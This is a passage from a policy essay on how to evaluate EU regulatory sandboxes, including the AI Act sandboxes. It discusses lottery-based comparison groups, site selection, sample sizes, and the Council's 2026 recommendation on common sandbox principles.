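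The trial also needs a fair comparison group. Regulators will object to admitting firms by lottery because they want the best projects, and Norwegian officials thought the choice of projects mattered more than anything else. Regulators can still select for quality by rejecting unsuitable applicants before drawing lots among the rest. Spain received 44 applications. If 24 had been good enough, a draw for the 12 places would have left 12 similar systems for comparison. If there are too few suitable applicants, the regulator can admit all of them and draw lots for who starts first. Researchers would then compare the two groups before the waiting group starts.

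The firms outside the sandbox may read its published reports and improve their systems, which would make the sandbox look less useful than it is. The trial can still show whether personal help achieves more than publishing guidance, a narrower question that matters to a finance ministry.

Choosing the countries matters as much as choosing the firms. Allcott's energy trials showed that results from the first volunteers overstate how well a measure works. The political scientists Naoki Egami and Diana Da In Lee developed a method for deliberately choosing a varied set of sites, so that a weighted average of them resembles each site left out as closely as possible.

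Suppose one country in a trial has 10 AI firms per million people and five officials supervising them, and another has 50 firms and 25 officials. A third country, outside the trial, has 30 firms and 15 officials, exactly halfway between them. If the sandbox's effect was 4% in the first country and 12% in the second, 8% is a reasonable forecast for the third. But no average of the two resembles a country with five firms and 60 officials, so the organisers should look for a trial site like that before they start. The method works best if the effect changes steadily with these traits. It would be misleading if, say, officials made no difference until there were at least 20 of them.

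Testing whether the effect differs between two types of country takes about four times as many systems as finding the average effect, if the difference is as large as the average effect. In the example above, that means about 360 systems in each group. At 12 per country, that would take 30 countries, and the EU has only 27. A joint trial could therefore show whether sandboxes help on average and whether the results are mostly in the same direction, but it would need several rounds to show which countries benefit most.

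### The Council's recommendation on sandboxes

On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, where member states' governments meet, announced that the governments had agreed common principles for regulatory sandboxes. According to the Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the Council recommends that member states set clear conditions for taking part, including who qualifies, who is liable and how a product reaches the market after the test. They should have procedures to stop tests that fail or could cause harm. The Council also encourages sandboxes that span several countries, and asks governments to share their experiences while protecting confidential information.

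All of this is voluntary. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) interprets the European Commission's September proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below, though it looked like modest coordination. If that is right, governments will use sandbox results to decide which rules to relax for everyone. Good evidence then matters more, because a mistake would affect far more people than the test did.

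The part of the recommendation most useful to other countries gives guidance on collecting and analysing sandbox results, and encourages member states and the Commission to write joint guidance on evaluation. The joint guidance could give 27 countries common outcomes to measure. It could also give them a shared way to count participants and satisfied firms, which would make activity reports easier to add up but wouldn't show what any sandbox achieved. Neither The Brussels Times nor the Commission's explanation of its proposal in 1848.nl's *Questions and answers on the European Innovation Act* mentions comparison groups, though the joint guidance could still require them.

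The Commission defines a sandbox as a framework that "results in evidence-based regulatory learning". This definition doesn't help with forecasting because it includes learning, which an evaluation should test for, and a scheme would still be called a sandbox if regulators learned nothing from it.

The Commission chose a recommendation partly to leave room for countries' different rules, resources and levels of innovation. These differences would be useful in a trial with deliberately varied sites. But when schemes differ in design as well as setting, it is hard to tell which of the two caused a better result. To separate them, governments would at least need to describe their designs in the same terms, for instance by stating whether they waive rules and how many staff work on each case.

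Encouraging cross-border sandboxes makes sense, since companies that can test in several countries at once have less reason to look for the most favorable regulator. But only two firms reached live testing in the financial regulators' joint scheme. The new recommendation asks countries to agree in advance how they will divide responsibilities, which might remove some of the obstacles.

The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for its proposed recommendation, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note to parliament. That is understandable because the recommendation is voluntary, but it leaves the EU with no published forecast to judge it against in a few years.

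The EU recommendation on regulatory sandboxes may not cover AI sandboxes. Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026) reproduces a press release in which the Commission said its proposal was for areas not yet covered by EU legislation. If the agreed text keeps that scope, the AI sandboxes that every member state must have by August 2027 will instead follow the AI Act and the Commission's detailed rules.

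Those rules are a better place to ask for evidence because they will be binding. The draft, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025), would require a record of what the participants did, alongside each project's plan and final report. National authorities would then have similar records for every system they admitted. The draft would also make participation free for small firms. CybeRights (2026), in a policy note for the authorities that will run these sandboxes, argues that the sandboxes will succeed only if officials design them for learning.

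A small addition to the rules would achieve much of this. Authorities could ask every applicant, including those they reject, for permission to contact them a year later and ask what became of the system. This is easy to do on the application form but much harder afterwards, when rejected firms may have changed their names, dropped their products or lost interest in helping the regulator that turned them down.
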